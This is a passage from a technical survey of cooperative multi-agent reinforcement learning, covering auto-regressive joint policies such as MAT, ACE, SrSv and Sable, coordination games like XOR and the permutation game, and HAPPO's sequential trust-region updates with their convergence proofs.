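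An experiment in *SrSv* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that shared observations can matter more than shared actions. It tested two reduced versions of a MAT-like method in StarCraft. One kept the encoder but dropped the step-by-step decoder, so agents shared observations but not actions. The other kept the decoder but dropped the encoder, so each agent had only its own observation and the earlier actions. Both performed worse than the full method, and the version without shared observations did worst. The comparison used one map and four training runs, and removing half of a network changes more than the information available to the agents, so the result may not carry over to other tasks.

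Fu and colleagues' policy also needed special training. They used attention to combine an agent's observation with a varying number of earlier actions, and drew a new execution order at every time step. They also added up the policy gradients for the first agent alone, the first two agents, the first three and so on. With four agents, this counts the first agent's gradient four times and the last agent's once.

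Fu and colleagues tested these choices on Bridge, a game in which two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions and one has to wait for the other. They wanted a single policy that sometimes sends one agent first and sometimes the other. They measured the variety of its choices by entropy, which is zero if the policy always does the same thing. With all three techniques the entropy was 0.74, but without the repeated gradients it fell to 0.02. Removing attention or the random order mainly made the results less consistent between runs. They acknowledge that their method learns more slowly than independent policies, particularly in large teams.

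### ACE: learning values along the chain

*ACE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) learns values and chooses actions by comparing them, whereas MAT learns action probabilities. ACE treats one decision by $n$ agents as $n$ successive decisions by a single agent. After agents 1 to $i$ have chosen, the intermediate state $s_{a_{1:i}}$ consists of the real state and the actions chosen so far. The team receives its reward only after the last agent has chosen.

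To choose an action, agent $i+1$ looks up the value of the intermediate state that each of its options would produce and takes the best one. Training moves each value towards a target:

$$\hat V(s_{a_{1:i}}) = \begin{cases} \gamma \max_{a_{i+1}} V(s_{a_{1:i+1}}) & \text{if } i < n, \\[4pt] r(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a'_1} V(s'_{a'_1}) & \text{if } i = n, \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next real state and $a'_1$ is the first agent's action there. This is the rule as Li and colleagues print it. Taken literally, it discounts by $\gamma^n$ per time step instead of $\gamma$. With eight agents and $\gamma = 0.99$, that means a factor of 0.92. Leaving $\gamma$ out of the top line restores the original problem.

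Information about earlier actions flows forward along the chain as part of each intermediate state. Information about later replies flows backward through the target, because the value of an agent's action depends on the best reply available to the next agent. In the Climb Game, this backward flow fixes the problem that misled agent 1 earlier. ACE uses agent 2's best reply instead of its average one, so agent 1's actions have targets of 11, 7 and 6, ignoring the discount. Agent 1 therefore chooses its first action and agent 2 completes the pair worth 11, provided that the team has tried enough combinations to learn their values.

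Li and colleagues argue that ACE inherits the convergence guarantees of single-agent Q-learning because the expanded problem has only one decision-maker. The standard guarantees apply to tables of values, but ACE uses a neural network. Expanding the problem also makes every episode $n$ times longer. Each update passes information back by only one decision, so it takes $n$ updates for a reward to affect the first agent's values.

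Evaluating all the options could take a lot of computation, since eight agents with five actions each produce 40 intermediate states per time step. ACE encodes the real state only once and adds a vector for each chosen action. If one StarCraft unit attacks another, for example, ACE adds one vector to the attacker's encoding and another to the target's. Later agents can then take into account that an enemy is already under attack. When Li and colleagues removed the vectors for targets, ACE performed worse but still beat QMIX by a wide margin on the two maps they tested.

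ACE is as centralised as MAT, since it uses the observations of all units. The expansion does not depend on Q-learning. Li and colleagues also combined it with PPO and got comparable results on one StarCraft map.

### SrSv: a separate value estimate for each agent

MAT gives every agent the same advantage, even though the later agents know more when they choose. Wan and colleagues' SrSv, short for "sequential rollout with sequential value estimation", keeps MAT's way of acting but gives each agent its own value estimate. It moves the value calculation from the encoder to the decoder, where it can take account of the earlier actions:

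$$V_i(\hat o^i, a_{1:i-1}) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{i:n} \sim \pi}\big[Q(\hat o^i, a_{1:i-1}, a_{i:n})\big].$$

This is the expected return after agents 1 to $i-1$ have chosen their actions, with the rest following their current policies. The table shows the resulting advantages in the crate game, assuming exact values and two robots that still choose at random.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Reward | MAT: advantage for both robots | SrSv: advantage for robot 2 |
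|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 10 | +6 | +5 |
| Left | Right | 0 | −4 | −5 |
| Right | Left | 0 | −4 | −3 |
| Right | Right | 6 | +2 | +3 |

SrSv compares robot 2's result with an estimate of 5 if robot 1 went left and 3 if robot 1 went right, so robot 2 receives no credit or blame for robot 1's choice. For the last agent, this is the same as COMA's baseline. Robot 1 benefits less because its estimate is still 4, and when it goes left its advantage is still +6 or −4, depending on what robot 2 does next. SrSv therefore removes the noise from earlier agents but not from later ones.

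Averaging over every possible action of the later agents would take a lot of computation, so the implementation uses their most probable actions as input. It then combines the agents' separate estimates using the decoder's attention weights. Wan and colleagues also tested a version that ignored the later agents' policies. It learned faster than MAT but more slowly than full SrSv, which suggests that information about both earlier and later agents helped.

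### Replacing attention

Attention compares every agent with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the team's size. Several newer designs use a running summary instead. The simplest form is a linear state-space model:

$$h_k = \bar A h_{k-1} + \bar B x_k, \qquad y_k = C h_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the $k$th input, $h_k$ is a summary of the inputs so far and $y_k$ is the output. Each new input requires one update of fixed size, however many inputs came before it.

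*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (Daniel, de Kock and colleagues, 2024) describes Multi-Agent Mamba, a version of MAT rebuilt around Mamba, a state-space model in which some matrices depend on the input. The sequence still runs over the agents in one time step. Mamba normally works in one direction, which suits the decoder because earlier agents must not have access to later agents' actions. In the encoder, every agent's observation should be available to all agents, so Daniel and colleagues ran Mamba forwards and backwards and added the results. They also designed a new block to combine the actions with the observations. Multi-Agent Mamba roughly matched MAT's performance, and its computing time grew in proportion to the number of agents.

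Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Sable*, replaced attention with retention, a mechanism from language modelling. In its basic form, retention gives position $k$ the output

$$y_k = \sum_{j \le k} \kappa^{\,k-j}\,(q_k \cdot k_j)\, v_j,$$

where $q_k$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are queries, keys and values, and the decay factor $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, gradually reduces the influence of older inputs. Without attention's softmax, the sum can be computed either all at once or by updating a running summary. Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025), in *Oryx*, explain that Sable uses both approaches. During training it splits long sequences into chunks and processes each chunk in parallel. When acting, it updates the summary and carries it from one time step to the next. This gives Sable the memory that MAT lacks. The rest is familiar, with an encoder that estimates values, a decoder that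 outputs actions and PPO's objective for training.

Formanek and colleagues adapted Sable to learn from a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the environment. They tested their method, Oryx, in a maze built to require both memory and coordination. Two agents must first choose different colours. They then briefly see where their goals are, and must remember the locations while getting past each other at a junction. The team receives a reward of 1 if both arrive. Trained on a dataset of mostly failed attempts, Oryx averaged 0.99. It averaged 0.58 without memory and scored zero without conditioning on earlier agents' actions. These results show that both features can be essential, but not how often they are needed in ordinary tasks.

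Oryx also combines sequential acting with a form of sequential updating. Its published algorithm updates the agents one after another in a random order, but each update takes the earlier agents' actions from the dataset rather than from their new policies. Its advantage for agent $i$ sums the terms of the advantage identity for agents 1 to $i$ only. When both robots go left in the crate game, robot 1 gets an advantage of +1 and robot 2 gets +6. This has the opposite effect to SrSv's estimates, because it keeps the noise of later choices out of early agents' advantages but still credits later agents with what the early ones did.

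*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains versions of Sable and Oryx on many tasks at once and reports that performance improves with model size up to a point, then levels off.

Bhattacharya and Bal (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision S4*, changed what the agents pass along the chain. Their method also learns from a fixed dataset, by predicting which action the recorded agents took given the reward still to come. Each agent has a state-space model that runs over time, and it passes its internal summary to the next agent:

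$$a_i, h_i = \pi_i(u_i, h_{i-1}).$$

The input $u_i$ includes the agent's observation, its previous action and the desired future reward. Each agent receives one message of fixed size, regardless of team size. During training, gradients flow back through these messages, so an agent can learn to send what the next agent needs. The matrices in S4, the state-space model used here, do not depend on the input, so training can process a whole episode in parallel. When acting, the agents use the model's step-by-step form.

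Unlike the input to MAT's decoder, the fixed-size message $h_i$ cannot include the sampled action, because the network computes $h_i$ together with the action probabilities, before the program draws an action. If robot 1 chooses between left and right at random, robot 2 can learn from the message that both were equally likely, but not which one robot 1 picked. If each agent always takes its most probable action, the message can identify that action exactly.

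## Which joint behaviours each scheme can represent

An auto-regressive joint policy can represent any probability distribution over the team's joint actions because later agents know what earlier ones have chosen, while independent actors can represent only some of these distributions. However, when every agent observes the full state, the wider range of policies does not raise the best return the team can achieve.

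### Mixtures in the XOR game

Fu and colleagues compare the two schemes on the XOR game. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2, and the team earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The two solutions, (1, 2) and (2, 1), are equally good.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose action 1. If they act independently, their expected reward is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

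With $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ the team always plays (1, 2), and with $p = 0$ and $q = 1$ it always plays (2, 1), earning 1 in both cases. An even mixture of the two solutions would need $p(1-q)$ and $(1-p)q$ both to equal 1/2, and $pq$ to equal 0. But if $pq = 0$, one agent never chooses action 1, which rules out one of the solutions. An auto-regressive policy can represent the even mixture because agent 2's choice can depend on agent 1's action. Agent 1 chooses each action with probability 1/2, and agent 2 takes the other action.

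| Joint action | Reward | Probability if both agents randomise evenly and independently | Probability if agent 2 responds to agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The independent agents fail half the time, and the auto-regressive ones never do. *A Cordial Sync* (2020) describes the restriction using a matrix of joint action probabilities, with agent 1's actions as rows and agent 2's as columns. Independent actors can only produce matrices of rank one, in which all rows are multiples of a single row. The even mixture has rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), so its rank is two.

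This restriction matters when agents learn by imitation. Suppose two agents train on recordings of an expert team that plays each XOR solution half the time. Each agent correctly learns to take each action half the time, but because they choose independently, they fail in half of their attempts. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) calls this an irreducible error, because it remains even when every agent has learned its own distribution exactly. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's joint distribution and the agents', the error is $\log 2$, or one bit, which is how much one expert's action reveals about the other's.

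*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same gap for a game in which exactly one of $N$ agents must act. An even mixture of the $N$ solutions has a divergence of $-(N-1)\log(1-1/N)$ from the closest independent policy. This is 0.69 for two agents and approaches 1 as the team grows. The paper's theorem contradicts this calculation, because it gives a lower bound of $\log N$, which exceeds the calculated value for three or more agents.

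### The permutation game

The permutation game extends XOR to $n$ agents with $n$ actions each. The team earns 1 if all the agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise, so there are $n!$ solutions. If every agent chooses uniformly at random, the team succeeds with probability

$$\frac{n!}{n^n}.$$

For four agents this is 24/256, or about 9.4%. For ten it is 0.036%, roughly one attempt in 2,756.

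In an auto-regressive policy, agent $i$ knows which $i-1$ actions its predecessors have taken. It can choose evenly among the $n-i+1$ that remain:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid a_{1:i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{n-i+1} & \text{if no earlier agent has taken } a_i, \\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With four agents, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Their product is 1/24, so the team plays each of the 24 solutions equally often and always succeeds. Fu and colleagues print the fraction as $1/(n-i)$, which is off by one. It would give the first of four agents a probability of 1/3 for each of its four actions and would require dividing by zero for the last agent.

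The entropy of this policy is $\log(n!)$, or 3.18 for four agents using natural logarithms. An optimal independent policy has an entropy of zero. Suppose one agent randomises between two actions. Its partners cannot tell which one it has taken, so they have to avoid both. That leaves $n-2$ actions for the other $n-1$ agents, so two agents must sometimes collide. Independent agents can therefore succeed every time only if each has a fixed action, such as agent $i$ always taking action $i$.

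Fu and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on the four-agent game, three times each. The auto-regressive policy learned to play all 24 solutions, while the independent policies always settled on a single one, which earns the same reward.

### Why independent actors lose no return in principle

Suppose every agent observes the full state, and consider the last decision the team makes. If it chooses joint action $a$ with probability $q(a)$, its expected return satisfies

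$$\sum_a q(a)\,Q^*(s,a) \le \max_a Q^*(s,a),$$

where $Q^*$ is the return when the team plays optimally afterwards. The left-hand side is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the value of the best joint action. The team therefore loses nothing by always choosing that action. The same reasoning then applies to the second-to-last decision, and so on back to the first. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, use this argument to prove that correlating the agents' actions does not raise the best achievable return.

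The resulting policy is deterministic, and a deterministic joint policy is always a product of separate policies. If the best joint action is $(a_1^*, \dots, a_n^*)$, each agent $i$ can play $a_i^*$ with probability 1. Independent actors can therefore match the best auto-regressive policy, as the crate-carrying robots do when both always go left.

The argument depends on full observation. In the locked-door example, robot 2 benefits from copying robot 1 because robot 1's action reveals something about the lock, so adding randomness alone would not help.

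Gupta and colleagues state a theorem that independent policies cannot always reach the optimum, but the difference in reward in their proof comes entirely from hidden information, not from independence. They begin with a game in which two agents must choose the same action, and acknowledge that independent actors can solve it. They then add a hidden fair coin and reward the agents only if both choose the action that matches the coin. Independent actors earn at most 0.5, while a policy that sees the coin earns 1. An auto-regressive policy that cannot see the coin also earns at most 0.5.

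Gupta and colleagues tested a similar problem. Six agents each receive a private random number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if the two agents with the highest numbers act and the others do not. If each agent acts whenever its own number exceeds 2/3, the team succeeds 32.9% of the time. Their method succeeded 95.7% of the time, but its agents exchange information about their observations before acting simultaneously. The result shows the value of sharing observations, and independent actors could also benefit from sharing if they could communicate.

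### What independent actors give up

Mixtures can increase the reward when something outside the team reacts to its policy. *A Cordial Sync* gives an example based on rock, paper, scissors, in which two agents face an adversary who sees their joint policy before moving. The best joint policy is for both agents to play the same move, chosen uniformly at random from the three. Independent actors cannot produce this mixture. The argument for a deterministic optimum fails here because the adversary's reply depends on the team's policy, so a joint action has no fixed value.

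Independent actors also cannot coordinate their exploration. At least two agents have to change their actions to try a different solution to the permutation game, and they will often collide if they experiment independently. A trained auto-regressive team can switch between solutions without failing, but it has no such advantage at the start of training, because the later agents have not yet learned to avoid their predecessors' actions. In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (2022), MAPPO failed to learn any valid strategy for the ten-agent game unless it first trained on a suitable sequence of other tasks.

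Simultaneous schemes also lose the ability to adapt to a partner's choice. If agent 2 in the XOR game always plays action 2, the team fails whenever a new partner also plays action 2. An auto-regressive agent 2 can switch to action 1 if it has learned to respond to both choices. If training has settled on a single solution, the agent may have had little practice with the other. Fu and colleagues mention adaptation and interaction with humans among the reasons for learning several solutions.

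Independence can also make a good policy harder to find, even when independent actors can represent it. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams* and describe policies between the two schemes. They represent the agents as points in a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second observes the first's action. A graph without arrows gives independent actors, and one with an arrow between every pair gives a full auto-regressive policy. With only some of the arrows, a team can correlate actions within small groups and keep the groups independent of one another.

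Agents can also correlate their actions without observing one another's choices if they all receive the same random signal $c$ before acting:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_c p(c \mid o)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid o, c).$$

*Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) proves that this form can represent every joint policy if the signal has as many possible values as there are joint actions. Fewer values are sometimes enough, contrary to the paper's claim that they always exclude some policies. For example, two agents with two actions each have four joint actions but need only two signal values. The signal can determine agent 1's action, and agent 2 can set its action probabilities separately for each value.

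### Identical policies are a separate limitation

Independent actors can still have different policies. If they share one network and receive identical inputs, they must also have the same action probabilities, which is a much stronger restriction. In the XOR game, two agents that each choose action 1 with probability $\alpha$ earn

$$2\alpha(1-\alpha) \le 0.5.$$

Kuba and colleagues show that the loss can grow exponentially with the size of the team. In their example, an even number $n$ of agents choose between 0 and 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. Agents with different policies can always earn 1. If they all choose 0 with probability $\theta$, their expected reward is $2\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$, which is highest at $\theta = 1/2$. The ratio to the optimum is then

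$$\frac{J^*_{\text{share}}}{J^*} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

For two agents this is the XOR game's 0.5, and for ten agents it is about 0.002.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the limits of independent policies with a task in which exactly two of five agents must act. They calculate that independent agents succeed at most 34.56% of the time, but they assume that every agent acts with the same probability. If agents 1 and 2 always act and the other three never do, the team succeeds every time without any communication.

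In the permutation game, agents with identical policies cannot beat uniform random play. Ten agents that share a network and receive no information about which agent is which would therefore not exceed 0.036%, however long they trained. This could explain MAPPO's failure on that game if its agents were set up this way.

Two simple remedies are to give each agent its own weights, or to share weights and give each agent an identity number as an extra input. Separate weights let the policies differ more freely, but they add parameters and leave each network with less data. An auto-regressive policy often needs neither remedy, because the earlier actions already give each agent a different input. Fu and colleagues omitted agent identities from their auto-regressive policy for this or a similar reason, and it still learned every solution to the four-agent permutation game.

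Kuba and colleagues also tested parameter sharing in two simulated robotics tasks, using HATRPO, a relative of HAPPO with an explicit trust region. Sharing led to worse final policies, particularly with six agents rather than two. This result cannot be attributed to the limits of identical policies alone, because sharing also breaks an assumption behind HATRPO's sequential updates. When one agent updates the shared weights, every other agent's policy changes too.

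### Why value decomposition cannot represent XOR

Value decomposition methods such as QMIX have a related limitation. They build the team value $Q_{\text{tot}}(a)$ from separate values $Q_i(a_i)$ and require the best joint action to consist of each agent's individually best action, so that agents can act without consulting one another. This requirement is called the Individual-Global-Max principle.

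No set of separate values for each agent can represent the team values in the XOR game, which should be 1 for (1, 2) and (2, 1) and 0 for the other two joint actions. If agent 1 values action 1 more highly than action 2, every best joint action must include agent 1's action 1, so (2, 1) gets a lower value than it should. The same problem arises if agent 2 values one action more highly. If both agents value their two actions equally, all four joint actions consist of individually best actions, so all four must have the same value.

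Fu and colleagues confirmed this by fitting three methods directly to the rewards. VDN adds the separate values, QMIX combines them more flexibly, and QPLEX can represent any team value that satisfies the principle. None fit the rewards exactly. When the methods instead learned from their own exploratory play, each correctly valued one of the two solutions at about 1, but the values of the other joint actions could be badly wrong. A team can therefore play XOR perfectly with an incorrect value table, just as independent actors can do so without representing the mixture.

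### Bridge: the same choice spread over time

The Bridge game, in which two agents cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, extends XOR to many time steps. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. The agents cannot occupy the same cell or swap places, so one has to step aside while the other crosses. Either agent can wait, and both solutions are equally good.

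The first experiment compared the rewards after training, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | −1.18 | 0.70 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 | 1.30 |
| Policy gradient, one policy for both agents | −0.64 | 0.02 |
| Policy gradient, shared weights with agent identities | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Policy gradient, separate weights | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Best possible | −0.48 | – |

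Independent actors reached the best possible reward once their policies could differ. The agents with identical policies did worse, but not disastrously, probably because Bridge gives them several chances to make different random moves. Once they do, their positions differ and they no longer receive identical observations. The two value-decomposition methods did worst and varied most between runs.

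The second experiment tested the three training techniques for auto-regressive policies. The table gives the policy's entropy when the agents stood at opposite ends of the bridge, with independent actors for comparison.

| Policy | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, separate weights | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Auto-regressive, all three training techniques | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Without repeated gradients for early agents | 0.02 | 0.01 |
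| Without random execution order | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Without attention | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The full method's entropy was close to 0.69, the value for an even choice between two plans. In recorded episodes, agent 1 sometimes crossed first and sometimes stepped aside, and agent 2 responded correctly in both cases. With independent policies, agent 1 always crossed first.

Without the repeated gradients, the policy settled on one solution even though it could represent both. An auto-regressive policy can therefore finish training without using the extra joint behaviours it can represent. The comparison with independent actors is also not entirely even, because the auto-regressive policy trained with a larger entropy bonus (a coefficient of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.01).

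### Alternating attacks in StarCraft

Fu and colleagues also found differences in behaviour on a StarCraft map where two marines fight one enemy. Marines with an auto-regressive policy stood still and took turns firing, one at each time step. The enemy moves towards whoever attacks it, so it kept changing direction and never reached either marine. Marines with independent policies instead kept moving to stay at a safe distance. In a football task, auto-regressive players passed the ball among all three attackers before scoring, while independent players took long shots.

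Independent actors can also represent policies that produce these behaviours. Two marines with memory, for example, could take turns by following a fixed schedule, without observing each other's current actions. But the experiments suggest that seeing a partner's choice makes such behaviour easier to learn.

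## Why simultaneous updates can make the team worse, and how sequential updates prevent it

Independent actors can represent a team's best joint policy when every agent observes the full state, but training still has to find it. If all the agents change their policies at once, the team can end up worse off even when each change would have helped on its own. Kuba and colleagues proved that updating the agents one after another can prevent this, without changing how the agents act.

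### Two good changes can combine badly

Kuba and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-step game in which two agents each choose a number and the reward is the product, $r = a_1 a_2$. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and training adjusts only the means, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Because the agents draw independently, the expected return is $J = \mu_1\mu_2$. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the initial expected return is −0.0625.

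The trust region in this example limits the KL divergence between each agent's old and new policies to 0.5. For two normal distributions with a variance of 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means, so each agent's mean can move by up to 1.

Agent 2's mean is positive, so agent 1 gains by raising its own mean as far as it can, to 0.75. Agent 1's mean is negative, so agent 2 gains by lowering its own, to −0.75.

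| Update | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Agent 2 only | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Both, simultaneously | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5625 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.9375 |

Either change alone would have raised the return by 0.25, but together they lower it by 0.5. If the means move by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the return changes by

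$$(\mu_1 + d_1)(\mu_2 + d_2) - \mu_1\mu_2 = d_1\mu_2 + d_2\mu_1 + d_1 d_2.$$

The terms $d_1\mu_2$ and $d_2\mu_1$ are the gains of 0.25 that each agent expected. The term $d_1 d_2$, which equals −1 here, is the effect of both agents moving at once, and neither agent accounts for it in a simultaneous update. In a sequential update, agent 2 works from agent 1's new mean of 0.75, so it raises its own mean instead of lowering it.

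The harm depends on the size of the step. If both agents move by a distance $d$ in their preferred directions, the return becomes $-(0.25 - d)^2$. This falls below the starting value only when $d$ exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to a KL limit of 0.125. Kuba and colleagues write that the reward decreases in the joint update direction, but this is true only of large steps. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) presents the same example more carefully, specifying a large learning rate. The expected gains grow in proportion to the step, while the effect of moving together grows with the square of the step, so small simultaneous steps are much safer. This may be one reason MAPPO works best with cautious updates.

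Zhong and colleagues also give an example with two actions. The team earns 0 if both agents choose action 0, 2 if their choices differ and −1 if both choose action 1. Suppose each agent currently chooses action 0 with probability 0.8. For either agent, action 0 is worth 0.4 on average and action 1 is worth 1.4. If both switch entirely to action 1 at the same time, the team earns −1, the worst possible result. The same happens whenever both agents start with a probability above 0.6 of choosing action 0. If agent 1 switches first and agent 2 takes the change into account, agent 2 chooses action 0 and the team earns 2.

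### The trust-region bound

The proof that sequential updates avoid this problem starts from a result for a single agent in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. If the agent changes its policy from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$, its new return satisfies

$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\, a\sim\bar\pi}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big] - C\, D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}(\pi,\bar\pi), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,a}|A_\pi(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

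Here $\rho_\pi$ measures how often the old policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and $D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence in the state where the policy changes most.

The expectation estimates the gain from the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visits. The true gain depends on the states the new policy visits, for which there are no data yet. The penalty covers the largest error this mismatch can cause. If the agent keeps its old policy, the expected advantage and the penalty are both zero. An agent that maximises the right-hand side therefore cannot lower its return.

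The bound also holds for a team if $\pi$ is the joint policy, but maximising it directly would mean searching over all the agents' policies together. In a simultaneous update, each agent instead maximises its own version of the bound, assuming that its partners keep their old policies. That assumption is false when the partners also update.

### Splitting the joint advantage

Kuba and colleagues divide the team's problem into one problem per agent by splitting the joint advantage. Let $Q_{1:m}(s, a_{1:m})$ be the expected return when agents 1 to $m$ take the actions $a_{1:m}$ and the remaining agents follow their current policies:

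$$Q_{1:m}(s, a_{1:m}) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{m+1:n}\sim\pi}\big[Q_\pi(s, a_{1:n})\big].$$

With no actions fixed, this is the value $V_\pi(s)$. With all of them fixed, it is the ordinary action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$. Agent $m$'s advantage, given its predecessors' actions, is the change from fixing one more action:

$$A_m(s, a_{1:m-1}, a_m) = Q_{1:m}(s, a_{1:m}) - Q_{1:m-1}(s, a_{1:m-1}).$$

When these differences are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

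$$\sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(s, a_{1:m-1}, a_m) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s) = A_\pi(s,a).$$

Kuba and colleagues call this identity the multi-agent advantage decomposition. It holds in every cooperative Markov game and for any order of the agents. Unlike QMIX, it does not restrict the form of the team's value. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem*, which introduced MAT, later used the identity to argue for acting in sequence.

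In the two-action game, the team's value is 0.6 when both agents choose action 0 with probability 0.8. For agent 1, action 0 has a value of 0.4 and action 1 has a value of 1.4, so their advantages are −0.2 and +0.8.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward | Agent 1's advantage | Agent 2's advantage, given agent 1's action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
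| 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −1.6 |

Each sum equals the reward minus 0.6, as it should. Reversing the order of the agents would divide the credit differently but leave the sums unchanged.

Agent 2's advantages also average to zero for each of agent 1's actions. After action 0, for example, $0.8 \times (-0.4) + 0.2 \times 1.6 = 0$. This holds in general because $Q_{1:m-1}$ is the average of $Q_{1:m}$ over agent $m$'s current policy.

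### The policy iteration step by step

Kuba and colleagues combine the decomposition with the trust-region bound. Because the agents choose independently, the KL divergence between two joint policies in a given state is the sum of the individual agents' divergences. The penalty therefore splits into one part per agent as well:

$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[L_m(\bar\pi_{1:m-1}, \bar\pi_m) - C\,D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_m,\bar\pi_m)\Big],$$

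$$L_m(\bar\pi_{1:m-1}, \bar\pi_m) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\ a_{1:m}\sim\bar\pi_{1:m}}\big[A_m(s, a_{1:m-1}, a_m)\big].$$

$L_m$ is agent $m$'s surrogate objective, an estimate of how much its change adds to the return. It uses the predecessors' new policies and the successors' old ones. Each round of the procedure then has four steps:

1. Compute the joint advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ for every state and every joint action under the current joint policy.
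2. Calculate the penalty coefficient $C$ from the largest of these advantages.
3. Draw a random update order.
4. Go through the agents in that order. Each one chooses the new policy that maximises its own bracketed term, $L_m - C\,D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}$, given the new policies of the agents before it.

Each agent can keep its old policy. The KL penalty is then zero, and so is $L_m$, because the agent's advantages average to zero under its old policy no matter how its predecessors have changed theirs. Each agent's maximum value of $L_m$ minus the penalty is therefore at least zero. The sum over agents is then also at least zero, so the return cannot fall. This is the monotonic improvement theorem, and it holds for any update order.

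The terms are easy to calculate in the game $r = a_1a_2$, which has only one step, so $\gamma$ is in effect zero and the penalty disappears. In the sequential update, agent 1's move to 0.75 contributes +0.25 and agent 2's move to 1.25 contributes +0.75, together raising the reward from −0.0625 to 0.9375. In the simultaneous update, agent 2's move to −0.75 contributes −0.75 given agent 1's new policy. Agent 2 would have done better to stay where it was, but it calculated its gain against agent 1's old policy.

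The theorem applies to the round as a whole. Wang and colleagues point out that, in HAPPO, one agent's update can still undo part of the gain from earlier agents' updates.

### Convergence to a Nash equilibrium

Kuba and colleagues also proved that the sequence of joint policies has at least one limit point and that every limit point is a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires exact advantages, finite sets of states and actions, and agents that observe the full state. It also relies on two further assumptions:

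- Every update order has a fixed, positive probability of being drawn in each round.
- Every policy gives each action at least some small probability $\eta$ in every state.

The return never falls and cannot exceed a fixed maximum, so it converges. At a limit point, the expected further improvement is zero. Every agent has some chance of updating first, while its partners still have their old policies, so no agent can increase its penalised objective by changing its policy alone.

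The KL penalty does not keep an agent from moving to a better policy. When an agent changes its policy slightly, its expected advantage in a state changes in proportion to the policy change, while the penalty grows roughly with the square of that change. If a better policy existed, a small enough step towards it would raise the expected advantage by more than the penalty. Each agent's policy is therefore already a best response to the others. This argument requires every state to affect the return, which Zhong and colleagues ensure by assuming that an episode can begin in any state.

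Because of the minimum probability $\eta$, the equilibrium is among policies that never rule out an action. With $\eta = 0.01$, the crate-carrying robots do best by each going left with probability 0.99, for a return of about 9.8 instead of 10. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes. It guarantees that the return converges but not that the policies do, so the team could keep moving between equally good equilibria.

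The equilibrium that agents reach may be a poor one. In *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested HAPPO and MAPPO on a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The three matching pairs are all equilibria and earn 5, 10 and 20. Both agents began by choosing the first action with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. Both methods settled on the pair worth 5. Liu and colleagues compare a Nash equilibrium in a cooperative game to a local optimum.

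*SeeUPO* (2026) proves a stronger result for a special case, convergence to the global optimum. The proof assumes that agents act in a fixed sequence, that there are no state transitions, and that training updates the agents in reverse order. Because the last agent learns first, each earlier agent can choose its action knowing that the agents after it already reply well. The same backward reasoning leads agent 1 to the best action in the Climb Game.

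### How HATRPO and HAPPO approximate the procedure

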